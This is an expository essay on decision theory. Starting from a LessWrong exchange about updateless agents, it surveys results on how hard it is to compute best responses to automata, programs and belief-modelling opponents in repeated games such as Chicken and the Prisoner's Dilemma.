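# Best-responding to a complicated agent, and whether optimising over policies avoids the difficulty

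## The question and the terms it is put in

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers, two firms or two computer programs may therefore each have a reason to work out what the other will do before acting. An agent best-responds when it picks whatever earns it the most given the other's behaviour. This seems harder the more the other agent thinks. One proposal is to stop following the other's reasoning and instead choose a policy, meaning a whole rule of conduct, by its overall results. People disagree about whether this removes the difficulty or only moves it elsewhere.

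A compact version of the dispute appeared in February 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum for decision theory and AI. On 8 February Martín Soto, who had worked on the subject with the researcher Abram Demski, posted *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* there. Soto was disputing a motto he kept hearing, that superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) will avoid various kinds of trouble with one another because they will be "updateless". An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the beliefs it held before making the observations in question, even if a later observation makes another action look better.

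Soto illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. On heads, a stranger asks for $100 and offers nothing in return. On tails, the stranger pays $1,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on heads. Anyone who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, the rule "pay on heads" has an expected value of $450 (half of −$100 plus half of $1,000) and the rule "refuse" has an expected value of zero, so the updateless agent pays.

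StrivingForLegibility asked on LessWrong whether every possible prior could lead to optimal behaviour, given unlimited observations (*All of StrivingForLegibility's Comments + Replies*). Soto replied that this was certainly not so, because the real world is so complex that a prior will miss a great deal, and multi-agent settings make that complexity "sky-rocket". He granted that it helps if a prior allows for its own gaps, but said a prior has to end somewhere, and he thought it ends long before an agent knows enough to commit itself for ever. He added that others might disagree.

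StrivingForLegibility saw a possible way around the difficulty. On the commenter's reading, the difficulty comes from trying to best-respond to another agent's cognition (the internal computation that produces its behaviour), which gets harder as that agent gets more complicated. Updateless agents might avoid this by optimising over joint policies, which consist of one policy for each agent and are scored by a shared standard of what is good for the group. The commenter hedged these claims with "I suspect", "I think" and "if I understand the problem you're pointing to". Soto did not answer the comment in the thread, so the reading is the commenter's alone.

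Soto had complained about what a prior leaves out, while the commenter was talking about the work of finding a response. The commenter's reading is still a fair guess, because elsewhere in the thread Soto argued that some tasks, including coordination without waste, get harder as the players get more intelligent. Deciding who is right requires some definitions.

### Actions, policies and responses

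An *action* is a single move. A *policy* is a complete rule that says what an agent does after every observation or history it might meet. In StrivingForLegibility's example, an agent sees a red or a blue light and can push a red or a blue button. "Push red on red, push blue on blue" is one of its four deterministic policies. The number grows very fast in longer games. If two agents with two actions each meet three times, and each remembers everything both have done, then each can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different situations. That gives each agent 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic policies. A policy may also randomise, in which case it gives a probability for each action.

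The two agents are Alice and Bob, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is Alice's average payoff when she follows policy *a* and Bob follows policy *b*. A *best response* to *b* is a policy *a*\* such that *u*(*a*\*, *b*) is at least as large as *u*(*a*, *b*) for every policy *a* available to her. If Alice does not know Bob's policy, she has to give each candidate *b* a weight *w*(*b*) for how likely she thinks it is. Her best response is then the policy *a* that maximises the sum of *w*(*b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) over all the candidates. Her weights before any play are her *prior*.

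A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. A *joint policy* also assigns a policy to each agent, but one evaluates the two policies as a whole, and a random signal that both agents see may coordinate them. A joint policy need not be an equilibrium, since it may assign an agent a policy that the agent would rather not follow.

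### Chicken

Soto and several of his commenters argue using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to go Straight or to Swerve. The ranking of the outcomes defines the game, and the exact numbers are chosen for convenience. In the version below, each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob: Straight | Bob: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Straight** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
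| **Alice: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |

If Bob swerves, Alice gets 5 by going Straight and 2 by swerving, so she should go Straight. If Bob goes Straight, she gets 0 by going Straight and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve. The same holds for Bob. Two pairs of actions are therefore equilibria: Alice goes Straight and Bob swerves, or Alice swerves and Bob goes Straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

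In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Suppose Bob goes Straight with probability *q*. Alice then expects 5(1 − *q*) from Straight and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q* from Swerve. The two are equal when 5 − 5*q* = 2 − *q*, so *q* = 3/4. If both drivers go Straight three times in four, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each expects 1.25. They crash in nine games out of sixteen, and both would be better off if both swerved.

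The same calculation shows that if they meet only once, Alice needs to know whether Bob's chance of going Straight is below or above 3/4, but nothing more about his state of mind. If it is below 3/4 she should go Straight, and if it is above 3/4 she should Swerve.

A joint policy can do better than all this. If a coin that both drivers see decides who goes Straight and who swerves, each has an expected payoff of 3. They cannot match that by randomising separately. If both use the same probability, they get at most 2.25 each, by going Straight one time in four. StrivingForLegibility proposes this kind of shared coin for Chicken.

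Chicken also shows that the definition of a best response leaves out how Bob would react to Alice's policy. Suppose Alice can see Bob's move before she makes her own. Her best reply to Straight is Swerve and her best reply to Swerve is Straight, so she might adopt the policy of always doing the opposite of what Bob does. If Bob knows this, he compares the 5 he gets by going Straight with the 1 he gets by swerving, and he goes Straight. Alice ends up with 1. If she had instead adopted the policy of going Straight whatever Bob did, and Bob had known this and cared only about his payoff, he would have swerved and she would have got 5. Soto describes this in terms of power, since an agent that makes its move depend on the other's move gives the other some control over it. A best response is defined with Bob's policy held fixed, whereas policy-level optimisation scores each of Alice's policies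 by what happens after Bob has reacted to it.

### Three tasks under one name

The phrase "best-responding to another agent's cognition" conflates three tasks of quite different difficulty: predicting the other agent's next move, computing a best response to a known policy, and finding a best response to an unknown policy. Ten rounds of Chicken are enough to show the differences. In this example, Bob's policy is to Swerve until Alice first goes Straight, and to go Straight in every round after that.

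Suppose Alice has only a perfect forecast of Bob's next move. In the first round the forecast is Swerve, so she goes Straight and collects 5. From then on the forecast is always Straight, so she swerves nine times for 1 each, which brings her total to 14. Every forecast is right and she always chooses the best reply to it, but she doesn't know how her own move will change Bob's later moves.

Now suppose Alice knows Bob's whole policy. She can swerve for nine rounds at 2 each and go Straight in the tenth for 5, which makes 23. Finding this plan takes only arithmetic. Bob is always either provoked or unprovoked. Once she has provoked him, the best she can get from *n* remaining rounds is *n*. While he is unprovoked, let *V*(*n*) be the best total she can get from *n* remaining rounds. *V*(1) = 5, and for longer games *V*(*n*) is the larger of 5 + (*n* − 1), if she provokes him now, and 2 +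 *V*(*n* − 1), if she waits. Waiting is better in every round except the last, so *V*(*n*) = 2*n* + 3. The calculation is the same whether Bob arrived at his policy after years of reflection or copied it from a friend. It would be longer if his policy had many more conditions to keep track of.

The hardest case is the one in which Alice has to find out what Bob's policy is. Suppose she thinks he is either the retaliator just described or a man who always swerves. As long as she swerves, the two behave identically. She can tell them apart only by going Straight, and if Bob is the retaliator she cannot take it back. If she goes Straight from the start and swerves only if he retaliates, she scores 50 against the man who always swerves and 14 against the retaliator. If she waits until the last round to go Straight, she scores 23 against either. If *p* is her prior probability that he always swerves,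 the early test has an expected score of 14 + 36*p*, which exceeds 23 when *p* is above 1/4. Testing in a middle round is never better than the better of these two options. Her best choice therefore depends on her prior, and better planning cannot correct a bad prior. If she gives retaliators zero probability and Bob is one, she goes Straight in the first round and finishes with 14.

Soto's remark about priors applies to the case where the other agent's policy is unknown. The commenter's phrase most naturally refers to predicting the other agent, and reproducing that agent's reasoning is one obvious method. With a joint policy, Alice could act without having to predict Bob, but she might still be unsure whether he will do his part.

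### Where the views part

There are three possible positions on the commenter's proposal. The first is that the difficulty is real, because predicting another agent and finding the best response takes more computation as that agent gains computing power, and becoming more capable oneself does not necessarily close the gap. The second, held by StrivingForLegibility, is that an agent can avoid the difficulty by comparing policies, or joint policies, by their results, since it then doesn't need to retrace the other agent's reasoning. The third, which is close to Soto's, is that choosing between policies only moves the difficulty, because an agent can't score a policy without beliefs about how others will react to it, and those beliefs have to come from a prior that is bound to be incomplete.

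They differ on four points, and there is evidence on each. More capable agents may not even be harder to respond to in practice. A more capable Bob might behave more regularly, and in a single game of Chicken Alice only has to judge whether he is above or below the 3/4 threshold.

Searching over policies avoids the difficulty only if it takes less computation than finding a best response. In the three-round game, each player has two million policies, which makes over four trillion pairs.

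Another question is whether agents can learn good policies from experience without any model of how the other agent reasons. If they can, much of the worry about cognition no longer applies, however difficult perfect prediction is.

The last issue is whether policies that agents choose separately will be compatible. Alice may settle on the joint policy in which she goes Straight and Bob swerves, while Bob settles on the reverse, by a standard that seems just as reasonable to him. Each then follows their own part and goes Straight, and they crash.

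## The case that best responses get harder as opponents gain computing power

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They consider a problem manageable if some procedure solves it in *polynomial* time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. When the growth is exponential, each extra unit of input can double the work, and the problem soon becomes too large for any computer. Since the 1980s, researchers have applied this measure to repeated games. They have a particular kind of machine play as Bob, give Alice its complete description, and ask how much work she must do to find a best response. The amount of work depends heavily on the kind of machine.

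### One known automaton

The weakest machine in this literature is the finite automaton, a strategy with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move decides which state comes next. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of that game two players choose to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, use, and with Alice's payoff first, a round looks like this:

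| | Bob: Cooperate | Bob: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice: Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move.

If Bob plays tit-for-tat, he has two states: *C*, in which he is about to cooperate, and *D*, in which he is about to defect. Alice sends him to *C* by cooperating and to *D* by defecting. As in the ten rounds of Chicken, she can ignore everything about the past except Bob's current state. This leaves her with a one-person decision problem called a Markov decision process, in which she chooses an action in each state, collects a payoff and moves to the next state.

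Suppose the game has no last round, and Alice values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Let *V*(*C*) and *V*(*D*) be the most she can expect in total from each state. Then:

- *V*(*C*) is the larger of 3 + δ*V*(*C*), if she cooperates, and 5 + δ*V*(*D*), if she defects.
- *V*(*D*) is the larger of 0 + δ*V*(*C*), if she cooperates, and 1 + δ*V*(*D*), if she defects.

When δ = 0.9, always cooperating gives *V*(*C*) = 3 + 0.9*V*(*C*), so *V*(*C*) = 30 and *V*(*D*) = 0.9 × 30 = 27. Defecting once in state *C* would give 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, less than 30. Defecting once in state *D* would give 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, less than 27. Neither change helps, so always cooperating is a best response. The totals for three plans show that a less patient Alice should behave differently.

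| Alice's plan | Total | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − δ) | 30 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5/(1 − δ²) | 26.3 | 6.67 | 5.21 |
| Always defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 14 | 6 | 5.25 |

Cooperation is best when δ is above 2/3, alternation when it lies between 1/4 and 2/3, and constant defection when it is below 1/4.

Each extra state in the automaton adds one equation, and standard methods solve such systems in polynomial time. In *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) point out a shortcut for the case where Alice cares about her long-run average payoff instead of a discounted total. Play against an automaton eventually settles into a cycle, so she need only compare the cycles that pass through each state at most once.

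A similar method works if Bob remembers only the last *k* rounds. For a game with *n* moves per player, *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) builds a graph with one point for each of the *n*^(2*k*) possible recent histories, and finds Alice's best response by searching the graph for the best cycle. In an infinitely repeated game, Alice never needs to remember more than *k* rounds herself, though she sometimes needs all *k*. The search takes polynomial time in the size of Bob's table of instructions, but the table grows quickly with *k*. With two moves per player, it has 1,024 rows if Bob remembers five rounds and 1,048,576 if he remembers ten.

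Randomising does not protect Bob either. Wang and Lin (2019) proved in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that if Bob gives every move positive probability after every recent history, Alice has a best response that uses no randomness. Their program solved most of the problems they tried in seconds.

Even against an automaton, finding a best response can take a more powerful kind of machine than playing it. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, observe that every automaton has a best response that is itself an automaton, but that there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer, has a finite program and as much memory as it needs, and can always find it.

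### Several automata, or one of several

Alice's best response can become much harder to compute as she faces more opponents. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, found that computing a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is "difficult" otherwise.

Counting states helps show why the result is plausible. Suppose Alice faces ten simple opponents, each with four states. Their descriptions are short, with only forty states in total. But what happens next depends on the state of every opponent at once, so her decision problem may have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, and each additional four-state opponent would multiply that number by four.

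The same multiplication can arise with a single opponent if Alice does not know which automaton he is using. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that finding a best response is then not a polynomial problem, and neither is checking whether a proposed automaton is a best response. If Alice considers ten automata possible, each with four states, then to plan ahead she must track the state each would be in after her moves so far. This again allows up to 4¹⁰ combinations, even before she rules out any candidates. Ben-Porath also shows that the problem is polynomial if the number of automata with positive probability is known in advance, for example because Bob can only use automata of a certain size. This holds even if Alice is also unsure which game she is playing.

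So far, Alice's own response could be as large as she liked. Papadimitriou (1992), in *On Players with a Bounded Number of States*, limited the number of states in the responding automaton. According to Mor and colleagues, the paper shows that designing the best automaton gets harder as this limit tightens.

A tighter limit on the number of states in Alice's automaton can make her best response harder to find, even though it leaves her fewer automata to choose from. Without a limit, she can settle her best move in each of Bob's states separately. A limit forces her to use the same move in situations that her automaton does not distinguish, so she has to choose her moves together. The limit can also lower her payoff. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.5, her best plan is to alternate, which takes two states and earns 6.67. With only one state, she must make the same move for ever, and she earns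 6.

### Opponents that run programs

Automata cannot play some quite natural strategies. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017), which expands on an earlier outline by Chen and Tang, gives the example of defecting exactly when the other player has defected more often than cooperated. A short computer program can follow this rule, but an automaton cannot, because the rule requires keeping a count that may grow without limit and an automaton has a fixed number of states.

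A short program can also describe a strategy that nobody could write out as a table. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies for the *n*-round Prisoner's Dilemma when strategies depend only on the other player's past moves. For ten rounds that is 2¹⁰²³, a number with 308 digits.

Chen and colleagues first limited Bob to a number of steps per move that is polynomial in the number of rounds. Alice knows his program and the length of the game, and asks whether any strategy would earn her at least a given total. The researchers proved that this question is *NP-complete*. Problems of this kind have answers that are quick to check, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

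The proof gives Bob a logical formula. He reads Alice's opening moves as an assignment of truth values to its variables, with "cooperate" standing for true and "defect" for false. If her assignment makes the formula true, he cooperates for the rest of the game, and if not, he defects. For example, if the formula is "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*)", Alice can open with cooperate, defect, cooperate, which makes *x* and *z* true and *y* false, and satisfies all three parts. With three variables, she could try all eight openings. With a hundred, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ openings, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Bob only has to check her assignment, which takes little computation.

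Alice needs heavy computation only to find her moves. Bob's program is deterministic, so once she has found them, she can store the whole sequence and play it from memory.

If Bob has a device that can instantly determine whether any such formula can be made true, he can set Alice a harder puzzle: find values for some of the variables such that no values of the others make the formula true. His device can check her answer. Chen and Tang showed that computing a best response to opponents with such a device is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts from polynomial time and NP. At every level of the hierarchy, raising Bob's computing power by one level also raises the problem of responding to him by one level.

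If Alice and Bob both move up a level, Alice is still one level short of what she needs in the worst case. This is the clearest support for the view that becoming more capable does not necessarily close the gap. It assumes that the levels differ, which is believed but unproved. It also assumes that Bob's program is fixed, and the problem is more complicated if he is trying to respond to her as well.

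Chen and colleagues also considered a Bob with *N* bits of memory, who applies a fixed rule to those bits and Alice's last move to obtain his new bits and his next move. Such a Bob is a finite automaton with up to 2*ᴺ* states, or 1,048,576 states for 20 bits. The method that worked for automata still works, but it runs on a list of states that may be exponentially longer than Bob's program.

Chen and colleagues proved that the problem in this form is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Whether a given Bob counts as easy to best-respond to therefore depends partly on how he is described.

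Alice can compute her response to this kind of Bob with polynomial memory, so here she does not need to belong to a higher class than he does. She may still need a bigger machine. Chen and colleagues showed that, in one version of the model and assuming a standard conjecture about memory, no fixed multiple of Bob's size (with a small allowance for the length of the game) is always enough to hold a best response. Even a thousand times his size, for example, would be too small against some opponents.

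Bob can also exploit Alice's limits. In an infinitely repeated game, Chen and colleagues have him ask a hard question in certain rounds, and Alice's move is her answer. He checks the answer in later rounds and defects forever if it was wrong. They chose the questions so that a machine with Bob's time allowance cannot answer them all, but a machine with somewhat more time can. A best response to Bob therefore exists, but none runs within his own time allowance. Strategies like this make some pairs of policies equilibria for players with limited time but not for players with more.

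### Opponents with no computable best response

Suppose Bob's program can run for any length of time, provided it always eventually produces a move. If the game has a known last round, Alice can in principle still find a best response by running his program against every possible sequence of her own moves and choosing the best one. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but it will finish. In an infinite game, she may be unable to compute a best response.

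*Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) assumes that players care about their long-run average payoff and constructs a program that has a best response, but none that a program can play. Nachbar and Zame proved a corresponding result for a large class of discounted games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) later established exactly which games allow such a program under the long-run average payoff.

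The construction is based on a classic fact about computers. Number all programs, and run program *t* with its own number as input. It either prints 0, prints something else, or runs for ever. Let *A* be the set of numbers whose programs print 0, and *B* the set of numbers whose programs print something else.

No program can reliably separate the numbers in *A* from those in *B*. Suppose a program *S* always stopped, and printed 1 for every number in *A*, 0 for every number in *B*, and either 1 or 0 for the rest. *S* has its own number, *s*. If *S* prints 0 when given *s*, then *s* belongs to *A*, and *S* should have printed 1. If *S* prints 1, then *s* belongs to *B*, and *S* should have printed 0. *S* fails on its own number in both cases, so no such program exists.

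Bob tests Alice on this impossible sorting task. In Chicken, every tenth round could be a test. In test number *t*, Alice must go Straight if *t* is in *A* and Swerve if *t* is in *B*, and she may do either if program *t* never stops. Bob usually doesn't know the right answer when the test takes place. He swerves anyway and keeps running program *t* in the background, a few more steps each round. If the program eventually stops and Alice's answer was wrong, he goes Straight in every later round. Each of his moves takes only a finite amount of work, so his strategy is computable.

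If Alice answers every test correctly, she gets at least 2 in each test round and 5 in every other round, an average of at least 4.7 per round. If Bob ever detects a wrong answer, her long-run average is at most 1. To avoid this, she has to be right about every number in *A* and every number in *B*, and a program that did this would be the impossible program *S*. Any program she uses must therefore fail some test, and Bob will detect the failure. A best response exists mathematically, since there is a fact about what the program does for each number, but no computer can carry it out.

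Dargaj and Simonsen proved that the trick requires only a weak condition on the game. Alice's *minmax* payoff is the lowest payoff Bob can hold her to when she replies as well as possible to his move. In Chicken it is 1, because Bob can go Straight and she can do no better than swerve. A program with a best response but no computable one exists exactly when some outcome of the one-round game gives Alice more than her minmax payoff. This is true of Chicken, where she can get 5, and of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

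The claim that best responses get harder as opponents gain computing power is false for Matching Pennies, a game in which Alice wins if the two players show the same side of a coin and Bob wins if they differ. Whichever side Bob shows, Alice could have won by matching it, so he cannot reward or punish her. If she has his program, she can run it before each round and copy the result. How hard Bob can make it for Alice to find a best response depends on the stakes he controls as much as on his computing power.

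It is also unclear why Bob would play such a strategy, since he crashes or forgoes payoffs to punish Alice. Dargaj and Simonsen addressed this by placing the tests in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which become so rare that they don't change the long-run average payoff. If the repeated game has an equilibrium in which Alice gets more than her minmax payoff, it also has one in which Bob sets these tests at no loss to himself. However, no computer can follow Alice's policy in that equilibrium, so two actual machines could not play it.

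Dargaj and Simonsen also described a computable strategy with no best response of any kind. In Chicken, Bob could go Straight until Alice first does so, in round *t*. After that he swerves, except in every (*t* + 1)th round. Her long-run average can be as high as (1 + 5*t*)/(*t* + 1), which is 4.6 if she first goes Straight in round 9 and 4.96 if she waits until round 99. Waiting longer is always better, but if she never goes Straight she gets at most 1. In practice this is a mild problem, because she can come as close to 5 as she likes.

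The examination is much harsher on approximate answers, partly because a single early mistake makes Alice lose everything. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, removed that feature by comparing Alice only with policies that make the same opening moves as hers. They still found a polynomial-time opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma against whom no computable policy is eventually within any margin smaller than one point per round of the best. They used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a point per round is a substantial loss.

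### Knowing the machine and learning it

In all these results, Alice knows Bob's program. If she has to discover it by playing, finding a best response can take many rounds even against a very simple opponent. Fortnow and Whang showed this with an automaton that works like a combination lock. Bob has a secret sequence of moves and defects until Alice plays it. After that he cooperates for as long as she defects, but if she ever cooperates, he starts over.

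If the secret is 20 moves long, the automaton needs only 21 states. If Alice has its description, she can read off the 20 moves, play them and defect from then on, earning 4 points a round. If she doesn't, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and Bob's moves don't show whether she is getting closer until she plays the right one. Fortnow and Whang proved that whatever strategy Alice uses, there is some secret of this length that she won't play in the first 2²⁰ moves. Against that secret, she earns at most 1 point a round during those moves. Each further move in the secret doubles the possible wait and adds only one state to the automaton.

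Alice has nothing to calculate here, so more computing power would not help her, but a good prior would. If she had reason to think that Bob had used his birthday, she might get in within a few attempts. This is Soto's difficulty, and it arises even though this Bob hardly thinks.

The combination-lock opponent behaves oddly, but an opponent with sensible aims can also be hard to learn. Mor and colleagues studied automata in the Prisoner's Dilemma that offer a reasonable bargain. Half of the *Q* states form a cycle that gives both players agreed average payoffs, and the other half form a punishment chain for anyone who leaves the cycle. A newcomer doesn't know which move keeps her in the cycle. If she guesses at each state, she completes it with probability (1/2)^(*Q*/2), or about one in a thousand for 20 states. Otherwise she lands in the chain. If the way out of the chain is a random sequence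 of moves, she faces the combination lock again, and learning takes exponential time.

Mor and colleagues then asked what would make an automaton learnable. They argued that the number of states is a poor guide, because an automaton whose states all prescribe the same action is simpler than a combination lock with as many states. They defined a class of simple automata, each of which achieves its bargain with as few states as possible and groups similar states together. Fewer than 24 × *Q*³ automata with *Q* states meet the definition, and Alice can learn which one she faces in polynomial time. With 100 states, there are fewer than 24 million candidates, whereas the way out of a random punishment chain of 50 moves could be any of about 10¹⁵ sequences.

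A long enough game also helps Alice. Fortnow and Whang described a computable strategy that eventually does as well as possible against any finite automaton, if we disregard the effects of Alice's opening moves. This exception is necessary because some opponents, which Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful", punish Alice forever for something she did early on, as the retaliator does in ten rounds of Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning can take exponentially many rounds, and the combination lock shows that no strategy avoids this. In Matching Pennies, where Bob can neither reward nor punish, a polynomial number of rounds is enough.

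### Worst cases and ordinary opponents

The theorems about known machines concern the hardest opponent in each class. Every stronger class contains the weaker ones, since a Turing machine can play tit-for-tat too, so the hardest case cannot become easier as the class grows. The theorems do not show whether a typical Bob becomes harder to best-respond to as he gains computing power. The proofs use opponents designed to be difficult, which set logic puzzles and examinations. Halpern remarks that people clearly do not find best responses by extensive computation, and typically rely on simple heuristics such as tit-for-tat.

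Long or sophisticated code can also produce simple behaviour. Bob might run a million lines of code that model the economy and the weather, and then copy Alice's last move every time. Her best response to him is the same as her best response to a two-state program that plays tit-for-tat. She may have trouble discovering this, because no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether it will always behave like tit-for-tat. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Chen and colleagues use to make a similar point about running times. She could watch him play instead, but that may not reveal his strategy either. A combination lock, for example, looks exactly like constant defection until its opponent plays the right sequence of moves.

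Alice can also approximate a best response if she discounts the future. Because distant rounds count for little, she can take Bob's program, try every sequence of her own moves for the next *n* rounds, and play the best. If payoffs are never negative, she loses at most a fraction δⁿ of the largest total those payoffs could give her in any infinite game. To get within 2 per cent at δ = 0.5, she has to look 6 rounds ahead and try 64 sequences. At δ = 0.9 she needs 38 rounds and about 275 billion sequences, and at δ = 0.99 she needs 390 rounds and 2³⁹⁰ sequences, which is too many to try. The method always finishes, even against the opponents Nachbar and Zame describe, against whom no program plays an exact best response. It becomes less useful as δ approaches 1, which is the case Fortnow and Whang studied for discounted games.

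These computing requirements are for a blind search, which ignores any pattern in what Bob does. Against tit-for-tat, two equations give the exact answer at every discount factor. The difficulty of finding a best response therefore depends heavily on how much pattern real opponents show, which only experiments can settle.

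## The case that mutual modelling makes it harder still

Alice can win Matching Pennies by running Bob's program and copying the result, but this stops working if Bob also has her program and runs it before he moves. His program starts a copy of hers, which starts a copy of his, and so on, so neither player ever shows a coin. Programs can sometimes avoid this loop by proving facts about each other's code instead of running it.

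The opponents who set logic puzzles and examinations checked Alice's moves but had no model of how she chose them. In Chicken, Bob has such a model. Each driver should go Straight if the probability that the other goes Straight is below 3/4, so Alice has to know what Bob believes about her, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The most literal way to best-respond to another agent's cognition is to include that agent's beliefs in one's own planning problem. The usual starting point is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which an agent gets only imperfect observations of the current state. The agent keeps a belief (a probability for each possible state) and revises it after each observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended this to worlds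 that contain other agents.

They illustrate it with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left and one round remains, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which beats listening when *p* is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it above the threshold, to about 0.97.

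In the two-player version, Bob listens at the same doors with his own imperfect hearing. If either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and everything Alice has heard becomes worthless. She therefore needs to judge whether Bob is about to open a door, which depends on growls that only he heard. An *interactive POMDP* describes her problem with the following parts:

- a set of interactive states, *S* × *M*, where *S* contains the physical states and *M* contains the possible models of Bob
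- the actions available to both players
- the probability that each pair of actions will change one physical state into another
- her possible observations and their probabilities
- her payoffs.

A model of Bob can be very simple, such as a finite automaton or the assumption that he picks every action equally often. An *intentional* model consists of his belief, available actions, senses and aims, and Alice assumes that he acts optimally given these. His belief covers the physical state and the possible models of Alice, so it includes her beliefs, which include his. After each move, Alice has to work out what Bob would have done under each model, what he would then have observed, and how he would have updated his belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither player can see or directly alter the other's model.

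The definition lets beliefs nest endlessly, in which case a computer can only approach the optimal plan. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut the nesting off at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other agent, a level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on.

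The number of possible models grows extremely fast with each level of belief. Suppose all probabilities are multiples of 10 per cent, and the players know everything about each other except their beliefs. A level-0 belief about the tiger can then take eleven values. A level-1 belief distributes 100 per cent, in multiples of 10, over 22 combinations of a tiger position and a level-0 belief.

| Level | What the belief is about | Combinations | Possible beliefs |
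|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tiger's position | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | The position and the other's level-0 belief | 22 | 44,352,165 |
| 2 | The position and the other's level-1 belief | 88,704,330 | about 8 × 10⁷² |

In practice Alice has to pick a few models and ignore the rest. If she considers at most *M* models at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that planning at level *l* takes about as much work as solving *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, she would have to solve ten POMDPs at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3. If the models at one level shared the same ten models below them, she could save much of this work by solving each of those once and reusing the answer. But solving even one POMDP is hard. When the game has a last round, it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and when the game has no last round, no procedure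 solves every case exactly.

At any fixed level, she can approximate her best response. The standard method improves its estimates in repeated passes, and each pass multiplies the error by no more than the discount factor. When that factor is 0.9, 22 passes cut the error to a tenth or less. This gives her a good plan for the models she has chosen, but it does not help if Bob fits none of them.

### One level short

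In Matching Pennies, Alice wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. The game shows why no level is a natural place to stop. Suppose a level-0 player shows Heads out of habit, and every player above level 0 assumes the other is exactly one level below them. This is cruder than an interactive POMDP, in which a player can consider all the lower levels at once.

| Level | Alice shows | Bob shows |
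|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

At level 2, Alice expects a level-1 Bob to show Tails, so she shows Tails too. A level-3 Bob expects this, shows Heads and wins. Whatever Alice's level *k*, a Bob at level *k* + 1 has the right model of her, while she has the wrong model of him. She could move up two levels and beat him, but then he could do the same.

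But more depth is not always better. A level-4 Bob shows Heads because he expects a level-3 Alice to show Tails, and he loses to a level-1 Alice. He would do better to spread his belief over several levels and learn from her moves which one she is at.

In Chicken, a deeper model of the other driver can even leave a driver worse off. If level-0 drivers choose at random with equal probability, a level-1 driver expects 2.5 from going Straight and 1.5 from swerving, so it goes Straight. A level-2 driver predicts this and swerves. The level-2 driver gets 1 and the level-1 driver gets 5, even though only the level-2 driver modelled its opponent correctly.

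Alice cannot solve the problem by removing the limit on how many levels deep she models Bob. As Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain, she would then have to model Bob's model of her in full, including the part where she models him. This self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

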